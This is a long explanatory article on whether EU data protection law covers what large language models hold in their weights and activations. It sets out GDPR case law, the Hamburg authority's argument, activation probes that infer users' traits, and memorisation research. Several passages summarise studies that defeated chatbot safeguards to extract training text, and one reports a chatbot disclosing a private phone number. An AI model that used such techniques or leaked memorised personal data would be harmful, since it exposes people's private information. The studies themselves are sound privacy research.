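# Could data protection law restrict what frontier AI models represent internally?

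## What data protection law covers and where a model holds information

Data protection law governs what organisations may do with information about people. The European Union's main data protection law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018. It is awkward to apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models on enormous collections of text, much of it about real people, and training produces a file of billions of numbers. Nobody writes facts about people into that file, but a chatbot that runs on it can name a politician's birthplace, and researchers have got such models to repeat passages of their training text, including personal details. While a model answers a question, it also computes numbers from which researchers can read estimates of the user's age, gender or education, even when the reply gives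 no sign of them.

Data protection law might cover the information a model holds internally, or only the text that goes in and comes out. If it covers the internal information, a person might demand that a developer correct or erase what a model represents about them, and a regulator might forbid a model from forming certain estimates of its users. If it covers only the text, a developer could comply by controlling what it trains on and what its chatbot outputs. The GDPR's definitions are broad enough to make the first reading defensible. But the leading cases concern records that people can read, such as an exam script or a server log, and it is not obvious how to apply them to numbers that even the developer cannot read directly.

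### The GDPR's working parts

The Regulation's *Article 4 Definitions* defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The person must be alive, and companies get no protection of their own. "Processing" is equally broad and includes collecting, storing, altering, consulting, using, disclosing and destroying personal data. The European Commission's plain-language guide, *Application of the GDPR*, lists shredding documents and storing IP addresses among its examples. Storage matters most for AI models, because if a model file contains personal data, keeping a copy on a server is processing even before anyone has asked the model a question.

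The Commission also describes the GDPR as technology neutral, meaning that it applies however an organisation stores the data. A developer therefore cannot escape it by arguing that a model is a new way of storing data, though whether a particular file contains personal data remains an open question. The Regulation also applies to companies with no office in the EU if they offer services, paid or free, to people there, so the American and Chinese developers of the leading models cannot avoid it by basing themselves elsewhere.

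The duties fall mainly on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf, as a payroll firm does for a brewery in one of the Commission's examples. These roles can be harder to assign with AI models, because one company may train a model and another may build a service on it.

A controller needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR for everything it does with personal data: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interest. There are no others. In *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose reading of EU law binds national courts, described the same six grounds in the GDPR's predecessor as an exhaustive list. Legitimate interest lets a controller process data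 without consent if it needs to do so for a legitimate purpose and the person's interests do not outweigh that purpose. This basis matters most for training because a developer cannot ask permission of everyone whose name appears on the web.

The rules are stricter for special category data, which reveal a person's health, ethnicity, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation or similar matters. Article 9 prohibits processing such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, and a company's legitimate interest is not by itself an exception. If a model's internal estimates turned out to be personal data, legitimate interest might be enough for an estimate that a user is probably about 40, but an estimate that the same user is probably Muslim or depressed would also need an Article 9 exception.

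People also have rights against the controller. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) sets them out article by article, and four matter here:

- access to one's data (Article 15)
- rectification of inaccurate data (Article 16)
- erasure (Article 17)
- objection to processing (Article 21)

All four are easy to picture with a customer database, where an employee can look up a row and correct or delete it, but a model doesn't store information in rows.

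### Two tests inside the definition

Everything above depends on whether information is personal data, meaning that it relates to a person and that someone can identify that person. If either condition is not met, the GDPR does not apply. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's national data protection authorities agree common guidance, builds on the same two conditions in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which it adopted as a draft for public consultation in July 2026.

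The leading case on the first question is the CJEU's *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017). Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked the institute that set it for all the data it held on him. In 2010 the institute sent him 17 documents but withheld his exam script, which it said contained no personal data. The Irish Supreme Court referred the dispute to the CJEU, which ruled against the institute. The Court held that information relates to a person when its content, purpose or effect links it to them. Nowak's answers were linked to him in all three ways, because their content reflected what he knew and how he reasoned, the institute collected them to assess him, and the result could affect his chances of entering the profession.

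The Court treated the examiner's comments in the same way. They are the examiner's assessment of the candidate, and the Court read "any information" to include opinions as well as facts. However, it did not count the exam questions as the candidate's data.

A link through any one of content, purpose or effect is enough. In the EDPB's examples, a medical record relates to the patient by its content, and a car's service record relates to the mechanic once someone uses it to check his productivity. A taxi firm's log of its cars' positions relates to the drivers even if the firm keeps it only to plan better routes, because it shows when they take breaks and the firm could treat them differently as a result. The EDPB adds that the link may not be visible until someone processes the data further. For example, aggregate statistics seem to describe only groups, but certain techniques can recover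 facts about individuals from them. Of the guidelines' points on the first question, this one bears most obviously on a trained model, which also condenses data about many people.

The CJEU has since made the first test easier to pass for opinions. *EDPS v SRB* (2025) concerned comments that former shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank had sent to the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that had handled the failure. The Court found that a personal opinion is so closely tied to its author that it relates to them without any separate study of its content, purpose or effect. On that reasoning, much of what people type into chatbots automatically relates to them.

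The second question is whether a person can be identified. Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, which PANELFIT's research guidelines quote in *Definition of Anonymous*, the answer should take into account "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone, whether by the controller or by another person. Singling out is one such means. Cost, time and the available technology should also be weighed.

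The CJEU applied this test in *Breyer*. German federal websites logged their visitors' IP addresses. These were dynamic addresses, which change with each new connection, so the government could not tell from the logs who had visited, and only the visitors' internet providers could. Patrick Breyer sued to stop the logging, and the Court had to decide whether an address was personal data for someone who could not identify the visitor alone. It held that one party need not have all the information needed for identification, as long as combining the information is a means reasonably likely to be used. That condition is not met if the law forbids combining it, or if doing so takes so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant in practice. German law did not let the provider give the name directly to the website operator, but after a cyberattack the operator could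 go to the authorities, who could obtain it. The addresses were therefore personal data for the government, subject to the German court's checks.

The same information can therefore be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. The CJEU confirmed this in the bank case, where the agency replaced the commenters' names with codes before sending the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Data coded this way can fall outside the law for a recipient with no realistic means of identifying the people, but not for the agency that keeps the key to the codes.

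The EDPB interprets identification as distinguishing a person from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, which does not require a name. On this reading, an advertising network that follows a browser from site to site under a pseudonym has identified the browser's user. A chatbot provider that gives each user an account would easily meet this standard. The test is harder to apply to people who appear only in the training data. The EDPB counts very complex analyses and inferences among the "means" of identification, and the available means change over time. As techniques improve, data that was once anonymous can become personal again. A model file could therefore become subject to data protection law without changing, because somebody had found a better way to extract the information it holds.

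The EU is negotiating the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to its digital laws. The member states' governments agreed their position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, written for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the governments want to keep the existing definition and make AI training easier. They will next negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission, so the two tests may still change.

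### Weights, activations and probes

A language model takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Software first cuts the text into tokens, fragments that are usually shorter than a word. *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a July 2024 discussion paper from Hamburg's data protection authority (the HmbBfDI), shows a common tokenizer splitting the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") into eight tokens, including "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller".

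During training, the model predicts each next token in a text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual token. The algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the correct token slightly more probable. Llama 3, an openly available model, comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. When training ends, the developer freezes the weights, and anyone who copies the file containing them has a copy of the model.

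Suppose the training text repeatedly accuses a particular person, Mia Müller, of lying. After training, the weights make "ller" more probable after "Mü", which is a fact about German surnames. They may also make "gelogen" ("lied") more probable after her full name, which looks much more like a fact about her. Both facts are spread across many weights that also serve other purposes, so no single weight records either one.

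Activations are the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt, and they are separate from its weights. The model converts the prompt's tokens into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with its own weights and passes the results to the next. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Activations depend on the particular prompt and disappear when the computation ends unless the operator saves them. An internal representation is a pattern in weights or activations that carries information about something and that the model can use.

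Researchers cannot read activations by eye, so they train a much smaller program, called a probe, to do it. An influential example is *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). It used LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model whose activations anyone can inspect, and thousands of synthetic conversations in which the imagined user had a known trait. It had 4,000 conversations for age, in four bands from under 13 to over 64, and others for gender, education and socioeconomic status. Researchers run each conversation through the model, record the activations, and fit a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of them to pick a category. If the classifier also picks correctly for conversations it has not seen, the activations carry the trait in an easily readable form. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) trained a separate probe for every layer and added a "no information"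 category, so that a probe did not have to guess a trait when the user had given no hint of it.

A probe's score needs careful handling, because the words of the prompt may already give the trait away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring it against a floor, meaning what simple inputs predict without the model, and a ceiling, meaning the best that anyone could predict from the full input. The useful quantity is the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

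share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one of Garg's experiments, small models had to combine the results of simulated studies. The probe recovered 78% of the range between the floor and the ceiling before the data changed, and 82% afterward. Its raw score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The lower raw score therefore doesn't by itself show that the models held less of the information.

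Garg also re-examined four well-known studies that had used probes to argue that language models represent geographic locations, the position in a board game, whether a statement is true, and user traits such as age and gender. This time the baseline was what the input's wording alone could predict. Some of the claims held up, but in other cases the wording accounted for most of the probe's success. A raw probe score for a user's age or gender therefore cannot show by itself that the model has inferred anything beyond what the user's words already reveal. This may matter less to a lawyer than to a scientist, because the GDPR's definition of personal data depends on whether information relates to a person, not on how hard it was to derive.

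A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Some prompts in *It's How You Ask* (2026) ended with a man's or a woman's name. A probe could identify the name's gender from the activations with an accuracy of at most 0.717, compared with 0.5 for chance, but the names had no effect on the model's output.

### The four places

A fact about a person can therefore sit in four places, and the law's grip on them differs.

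| Place | Form | How long it lasts | Does the GDPR reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Readable text | As long as the developer keeps it | Yes |
| Weights | Numbers fixed by training | As long as a copy of the model exists | Disputed |
| Activations | Temporary numbers for one prompt | Until the computation ends, unless the operator saves them | Unsettled |
| Output | Readable text | As long as anyone keeps it | Yes |

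The HmbBfDI's position on the two clear cases is useful evidence because it interprets the law narrowly on everything between them. It accepts that training on personal data must comply with the GDPR. It also accepts that if a chatbot gives false information about someone, that person can demand access, rectification and, where applicable, erasure from the organisation that runs the chatbot, at least for the output and the prompt that produced it.

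The Hamburg authority argues that a model's weights contain no personal data. In its view, they fail the first test because they store only fragments of language and the relations between them, with no targeted link to any individual. It doubts that extraction attacks change this, because they may require disproportionate effort under *Breyer*. It therefore concludes that storing a model is not processing, and that a developer's unlawful training does not make a customer's use of the finished model unlawful. The EDPB declined to go that far in its December 2024 opinion on AI models and called for a case-by-case assessment.

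Activations have had much less attention. Hamburg's argument is about what a model stores, and a model does not normally store its activations. The provider's servers produce them while handling a prompt from a user the provider can often identify, and handling that prompt is certainly processing. It is unclear whether an estimate that exists only briefly during the computation is separate personal data with its own duties.

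### The argument in five premises

Below, "inference" has its data protection meaning, a conclusion drawn about a person, rather than the engineering meaning of running a model. An unstated inference is one that is present in a model's activations but not in its output. The case for legal limits on what a model represents, as opposed to what it outputs, rests on five claims.

1. A model's weights can be personal data.
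2. Inferences about people are personal data.
3. An unstated inference is processing.
4. Legal duties then attach to the internal representation, and not only to the output.
5. Developers can carry out those duties.

The first premise mostly concerns people in the training data, and the next two mostly concern users. One can be false when another is true. For example, a court could agree with Hamburg about the weights and still hold that an estimate of a user's religion falls under Article 9 while the model is computing it. Someone who accepts all three can still reject the fourth by arguing that an output filter protects people well enough.

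If the fifth failed, developers would not obviously escape the other four. In *Nowak*, the CJEU held that whether something is personal data does not depend on the rights that would follow from that classification. It classified the exam script first, then worked out how those rights could sensibly apply to it. A candidate cannot use the right to rectification to correct wrong answers after the exam, but can use it if their script was mixed up with someone else's. A court that took the same approach to a language model would decide what the model contains before asking whether anyone knows how to correct it.

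## What language models memorise about people

A model's weights can be personal data only if they hold information about particular people. The evidence that they do is strong for famous people and for text that appears many times on the web, but much weaker for a private person whose phone number appears on one or two pages. Some results that looked like leaked contact details were probably good guesses.

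### Memorisation, knowledge and lucky guesses

Verbatim memorisation is the retention of an exact string, such as a phone number or a paragraph. Researchers usually test for this by prompting the model with the first part of a passage from its training data and checking whether it continues with exactly the rest. Extractable memorisation also requires that someone could get the string out by prompting the model a realistic number of times. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues proposed this condition in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), after finding text that models had memorised but would almost never produce.

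Factual knowledge is a looser form of memorisation than either. A model can give a politician's birthplace without repeating any sentence from its training data. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) treats this as a weaker form of verbatim memorisation. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) breaks such knowledge into units of a person, a property and a value, such as a name, "place of birth" and "Leeds". It defines a model as holding a fact if the model has learned the link between these well enough for someone to recover it by running the model. This form probably matters most to the people concerned, because they rarely care whether a chatbot has the original wording.

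Membership inference tries to tell whether a record was in the training data, usually by checking whether the model predicts the text unusually well. A positive result shows that the record left a trace in the model, but not that anyone can extract the record. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models for which membership inference scored 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing, even though they could not extract a single passage. They also predict that the method will do no better than guessing on the average record in a modern model, because such models train on so much text. Such a model could still have memorised a minority of records well.

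The opposite error is to mistake a correct guess for memorisation. A model that has never seen Jane Smith's email address may still produce it if her employer builds every address from first name, last name and company. To avoid this error, the 2026 paper by Cooper and colleagues uses a matched comparison. Researchers run the same test on training text and on similar text that the model cannot have seen, and count only the success beyond that achieved on the unseen text. In one demonstration, Cooper and colleagues used an existing prompt-search technique to make Llama 2 13B produce the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's well-known line about missed shots. The same technique made it produce a remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson from the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training had ended. The model may well have memorised the Gretzky line, but producing it under this technique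 is not evidence that it did.

They then measured the size of the error with OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training period and 5,000 from entries dated after it, and gave the model the first 50 tokens of each. It correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.54% of the training passages, while the rate they certified for unseen passages was 1.84%. Predictability could therefore account for about a quarter of the apparent memorisation. With 50-token continuations the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

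Most personal details are short, but they can still be evidence of memorisation. The strength of that evidence depends on how predictable a string is, and length is only a rough guide to predictability. The last seven digits of a phone number take up at most seven tokens, yet a blind guess would be right only once in ten million tries. An email address built from its owner's name is longer but far easier to guess.

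### The probability of extraction

A chatbot usually picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model computes, so the same prompt can give different answers. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks quickly as the string gets longer. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 50-token passage in which every token has a 90% chance of being picked, which leaves the whole passage with a chance of only about 0.5%.

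Suppose one sample reproduces a string with probability p. It misses with probability 1 − p, and n independent samples all miss with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the string at least once is therefore:

P(at least once in n samples) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model gives a phone number in one answer out of a thousand, a single question will almost certainly not reveal it. The chance of seeing it at least once rises to about 10% after 100 samples, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after 3,000. Researchers who have the weights can calculate the probability of a single answer containing the number by running the true string through the model and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, without drawing all those samples. This method, called probabilistic extraction, detects memorised text that a test of one answer per prompt would miss.

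A stranger who doesn't already know the real number can't be sure which of the thousand answers is right, so the 63% overstates the danger in that respect. But it understates the danger when many people ask. If a million users each asked the chatbot the same question once, about a thousand of them would get the real number.

### What researchers have extracted

Carlini and colleagues published the early landmark study in 2021. According to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), they extracted hundreds of exact training sequences, some of them rare and sensitive, using only the model's inputs and outputs. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues used simple prompts to defeat ChatGPT's safeguards and make it reproduce training text word for word. These studies showed that training text could be extracted, but not how much a given model had memorised of a given work or person.

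*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. Such averages are a poor guide to any particular text. In a 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. They slid a 100-token window along each book, prompted the model with the first 50 tokens and computed the probability that it would produce the next 50. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages sampled from the whole collection of books, but effectively all of Orwell's *1984*. Passages that it would reproduce at least once in a hundred tries covered 91% of the first *Harry Potter* book. For *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel, the figure was 0.38%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%. In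 books published after training, almost nothing reached that threshold except copyright notices and popular quotations.

The 2026 paper by Cooper and colleagues lowered the threshold by comparing each book with a later one by the same author. On that measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some of the rest could not practically be extracted by sampling. A passage with a probability of 10^−21 would need about 3 × 10^21 attempts for a 95% chance of appearing once, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. Weights can therefore hold far more than anyone could extract by sampling, which is directly relevant to the legal test of "means reasonably likely to be used".

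Commercial chatbots add safeguards on top of the model, such as training it to refuse and filtering its output. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025, using different settings for each. In their best single runs they recovered these shares of the first *Harry Potter* book almost word for word:

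| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did they have to defeat safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

Most of the experiments on other books recovered 10% or less of the text. The low figure for GPT-4.1 is weak evidence about what its weights store, because the model refused to continue after the first chapter and may have memorised more than it output.

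### How much a model can hold

A model cannot memorise everything it reads, and Morris and colleagues tried to measure the limit. They trained small models, of 100,000 to 20 million parameters (another word for weights), on random sequences of tokens. Random sequences contain no patterns to learn, so if a model predicts them better than chance, it must have stored them. The amount stored is the number of bits needed to write the data down, minus the number still needed when the trained model is available to help:

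bits memorised = bits without the model − bits with the model

As they enlarged the dataset, the amount memorised rose and then stopped, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

Estimates of capacity per parameter depend on the set-up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, derived from artificial facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a version of the random-data test to a different family of models and got about 0.8 bits per parameter. The results more consistently show that capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

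If the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter held for a model with 8 billion parameters, which is a long extrapolation, the model could store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues put the training text of one such model at around 7 terabytes, roughly 2,000 times as much, so the model must lose nearly all the detail. But a ten-digit phone number contains only about 33 bits, which would take up nine or ten parameters, and storing whose number it is would take somewhat more. The model therefore has plenty of room for personal details, though whether it stores a given one depends on training.

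Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorise individual passages until they run out of capacity and then rely increasingly on general patterns. Once the dataset was large enough, their models reproduced training passages no more often than passages outside the training data. Another model can nevertheless recite *1984*, probably because the web holds many copies and quotations of such a famous novel, whereas Morris and colleagues had carefully removed duplicates from their data.

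### Email addresses and phone numbers

*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) examined contact details rather than books, which are convenient to study but aren't personal data in the relevant sense. The researchers searched the Pile, a public training collection that they estimate contains 12.6 million email addresses, and checked a sample by hand to get 483 real email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers. They gave the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, up to 80 tokens of the text before each item. The largest model they tested completed 13.6% of the items exactly, and the smallest 2.7%.

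| Parameters | Email addresses | IP addresses | US phone numbers | US phone numbers with +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 2.3% | 4.7% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 1 billion | 12.6% | 7.9% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| 6.9 billion | 19.6% | 14.2% | 3.3% | 4.9% |

The phone figures are based on very little data, working out at six phone numbers out of 142 for the largest model. The email figures are more reliable but have a different problem, because the 80 tokens before an email address often include its owner's name or employer.

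Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested how much models rely on cues in the prompt to complete personal details, in 32 languages and with models of up to 13 billion parameters. For each email address or phone number, they measured how much of it already appeared in the prompt. Their largest model completed 1.08% of email addresses exactly. About 90% of each completed address overlapped with the prompt, compared with 50% for the failures. Among cases with less than half overlapping, the success rate was almost zero. The same model completed 0.23% of phone numbers, many of which followed a fax number or extension that differed by a digit or two. Giving some of a person's details, such as their name, and asking for the missing one recovered 0.06% of email addresses and less than 0.01% of phone numbers.

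Luo and colleagues conclude that cues explain reported leaks better than memorisation does. This is persuasive for email addresses and should lower confidence in the 19.6% above. Models may still have memorised some contact details, because excluding guessable addresses also excludes any that a model had stored but could have guessed. The success rates in both studies are also based on only one continuation per prompt, built from the most probable token at each step, so the phone number in the earlier example, which appears once in a thousand answers, would normally count as a failure.

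*Hubble* (2025) studies memorisation in a controlled experiment. It compares pairs of models trained in the same way, except that one model's training data also contained planted text, including biographies. The models had 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. Memorisation depended on how often the planted text appeared relative to the size of the dataset, so a password that appeared once was memorised better in a small dataset than in a large one. Models could also forget sensitive text that appeared early in training and did not appear again.

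News reports are weaker evidence of memorisation, because a chatbot can take a phone number from its weights, find it through a web search or make up one that happens to belong to someone, and readers cannot tell which from the answer alone. The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025) records that Meta's assistant gave a user a private person's number as the contact number for a train company. In Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026), a journalist describes getting old but genuine details from ChatGPT.

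### Public figures and private people

Repetition in the training data, larger models and longer prompts are all known to increase memorisation. Nolte and colleagues trace these three findings to a 2022 study by Carlini and colleagues, and later work mostly supports them. Prompt length can have a very large effect. In the book study by Cooper and colleagues, 50-token prompts recovered about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B, and 800-token prompts recovered nearly 80%. Model size only partly predicts memorisation, because training choices also matter. The same Llama model had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size from other developers had memorised about 4% and 6%.

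Language models memorise public figures and private people differently, mainly because public figures' details are repeated more often in the training data. Thousands of documents mention a president's birthplace in different words, so the model learns the link between the person and the place and can state it however the question is phrased, in almost all cases. A private person's phone number may appear on only one page. If the model retains the number at all, it may do so only as part of that page's text, and may need a long stretch of that text as a prompt to reproduce it. A chatbot can therefore fail to answer a direct question about someone even though that person's details are in its weights.

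Rarity makes memorisation less likely but more serious when it happens. Carlini and colleagues introduced a measure of this in 2021, called k-eidetic memorisation, which *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) defines formally. A string is k-eidetic memorised if someone can extract it from the model and it appears in at most k training examples. Nobody minds that a model has learned a common word, which has a very large k. But a name and phone number that appear in a single document have a k of 1, and the model may be one of the few places where a stranger could come across them.

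Models also make mistakes about people who rarely appear in their training data. According to Staufer, a model may lump these people together with others like them, which limits its ability to reconstruct individual details, and may invent attributes when the prompt gives it little to distinguish them. The weights may therefore hold a true detail about a private person, a stereotype or nothing, and the chatbot's answer can sound equally confident in each case.

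### How a model represents a named person

Extraction shows only what a model outputs, but other researchers have found signals tied to names inside models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied two of Google's Gemma 2 models using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features, few of which are active at any one time. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

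One feature was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones. The "unknown" feature responded to "Michael Joordan" but not to the correct spelling. To test whether these features affect the answers, the researchers increased their activity in the chat version of the smaller model. Increasing the "unknown" feature made the model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names, and could make it decline a question about a famous player. Increasing the "known" feature could make it invent facts about a player who does not exist. The signal for recognising a name is thus partly separate from the facts about the person, which may be one reason chatbots make things up about people whose names merely look familiar.

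In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for single neurons, the small units inside a model's layers, that respond to one person or place. They took 200 popular names of people, cities, countries and the like, ran varied prompts for each, and identified the neuron with the strongest and most consistent response. The clearest results came from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. When they reversed the activation of the neuron for Barack Obama, the model's score for recalling facts about him fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Donald Trump barely changed. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this kind of test. The Obama neuron was also the top match for most misspellings of his name, which suggests that it responds to the person rather than to a string of letters.

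The reverse experiment reveals more about how facts are stored. The researchers replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", set the model's activations at that point to an average over many names, and then switched on the neuron for the missing name. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, the start of a correct answer was among its five most probable next tokens 63% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they switched on a neuron for some other name. The question no longer identified anyone, so the answer must have come from the weights. The neuron works more like an index entry than a record, because the rest of the model uses it to retrieve facts, such as the spouse's name, that are stored elsewhere.

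For well-known people, this is hard to reconcile with the Hamburg authority's view that weights contain only fragments of language with no targeted link to an individual. But the effects were weaker in the other six models that Yona and colleagues tested. They also deliberately chose popular names, and about a third of those failed the test even in Qwen. The results do not establish that a person who appears in a handful of documents has a neuron of their own.

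## Whether a model's weights are personal data

In July 2024 the HmbBfDI published the most complete official argument that a language model contains no personal data. The authority has since stopped relying on it, and the EDPB has adopted a different test. The argument still matters because industry groups use parts of it, and because it is partly right about private people, whose details are much harder to extract from a model than a president's birthplace.

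### The Hamburg argument

The authority first separates the model from the system around it. Besides the model, a chatbot has an interface, input and output filters, and often a database or web search that adds material to the user's prompt. If the chatbot names someone's employer, that information may have come from any of these parts. The rest of the argument concerns only the model and has four premises.

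The first is that training breaks text into fragments. No part of the model holds the name "Mia Müller" as such, and the name's fragments aren't specific to her. For example, the token "ogen" ends both "gelogen" ("lied") and "personenbezogen" ("personal", as in "personal data").

Next, the authority argues that training keeps only the relations between fragments, which it calls embeddings. (Strictly, embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent tokens, and much of what a model learns is in its other weights, but the argument does not depend on this distinction.) It adds that training discards references to individuals and keeps general patterns, and that a model composes each answer afresh instead of looking it up. It also rejects a comparison with encryption, because an encrypted file contains everything in the original and can be restored with the right key, while no key can restore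 a model's training data.

The third premise is a legal one, drawn from the CJEU's cases on personal data. These concerned such things as IP addresses, exam answers, vehicle identification numbers and the code that records a web user's advertising consents. The authority finds that each of these serves to point to a particular person, or to something that belongs to that person. On its reading, neither a token nor the tendency of "ller" to follow "Mü" does this, so the weights do not relate to anyone and there is no need to ask who could be identified from them.

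The last premise deals with researchers' success in extracting training text. The authority replies that a plausible detail in a model's output may be a coincidence, and that checking it requires the training data, which developers rarely publish. Under *Breyer*, unlawful or disproportionate means of identification do not count when deciding whether data is personal. Attacks take expertise that ordinary users lack, and German criminal law may forbid getting around a developer's safeguards. Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries in their 2023 attack, but the authority objects that this leaves out their time, their skill and the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text.

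These premises support the authority's three conclusions: storing a model is not processing personal data, people's rights cover only a chatbot's input and output, and unlawful training does not make later use of the model unlawful.

Denmark's data protection authority had taken a similar view in October 2023. According to the HmbBfDI, the Danish guidance treats a model as the result of processing personal data, much like a statistical report. On this view, a model isn't personal data, just as a report that contains only conclusions and aggregated figures isn't.

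### How the premises hold up

It is true that a model stores names as fragments, but this does little to show that its weights are not personal data. A word processor also stores "Mia Müller" as codes for single letters, and the information about her is in their arrangement, not in any single code. Nolte and colleagues add that format is irrelevant under the GDPR, so a JPEG or MP3 file can be personal data even though nobody can read it directly.

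Whether the weights are personal data depends on how much of the arrangement of the training text they preserve. The authority's example, "Mü" followed by "ller", is a general pattern of German surnames. But a model that can recite most of *1984* has kept far more than the general patterns of English, and the neuron experiments found links between particular people and facts about them. The authority is right that nobody can reconstruct the whole training set, since a model has room for only a tiny part of it, but under the GDPR one recoverable sentence about a person would be enough to make the weights personal data.

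Nolte and colleagues compare training to compressing data into a ZIP file. A heavily compressed photograph is a closer comparison, because a ZIP file restores the original exactly, while the photograph permanently loses much of its detail but may still show a recognisable face. They also point out that information need not be fully accurate to be personal data, so a model's weights could still be personal data even though its answers are probabilistic and often wrong.

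The legal premise is the weakest of the four. Under *Nowak*, information can relate to a person through its content alone. The authority also required that somebody had created the information to identify or assess a person, but this was only an incidental feature of the CJEU's cases. If a model's weights reliably yield the statement that Mia Müller lied, the content is about her, even if nobody created the weights to identify or assess her.

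Nolte and colleagues also tried to show directly that weights store personal data. They used an editing method called MEMIT to alter GPT-J 6B, an open model, so that it completed a sentence about the US president's last name with "Macron" instead of "Trump". The edit didn't change the model's answer to a question about the Eiffel Tower, which suggests that the link between the presidency and Trump depends on particular weights. But when they asked about the president in different words, the model still answered "Trump". The experiment is therefore good evidence that the weights hold a fact about a person, but not that they hold it in one place. Nolte and colleagues chose a well-known fact to avoid exposing anyone less famous. Their legal argument does apply to any personal data, as they maintain, but an experiment on a president can't show whether a model holds a private person's phone number.

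They reply to the Danish comparison that nobody can type a name into a statistical report and get back information about that person. The comparison is also weak because statistical reports are not always anonymous. The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation give the example of a company that reports paying its engineers €550,000 a year in total. An internal report shows that there are six engineers, and that the five in one team are paid €480,000 in total. Anyone with both reports can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. A report is anonymous only if nobody can realistically work back to individuals in this way, so calling a model a statistical report does not settle whether it is anonymous. The EDPB also lists attacks on supposedly anonymous AI models among the advanced techniques for recovering individual data from aggregates.

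The premise about effort holds up better, but only partly. The authority was right that a model's output can match its training data by coincidence, and studies by Luo and colleagues and by Cooper and colleagues have since shown how often a good guess can look like memorisation. But the authority also claimed that models typically reproduce training data only under targeted attack. That no longer fits the evidence, since Ahmed and colleagues extracted most of a *Harry Potter* book from two commercial models without defeating their safeguards. A chatbot can also give out personal data in answer to an ordinary question, such as where a politician was born.

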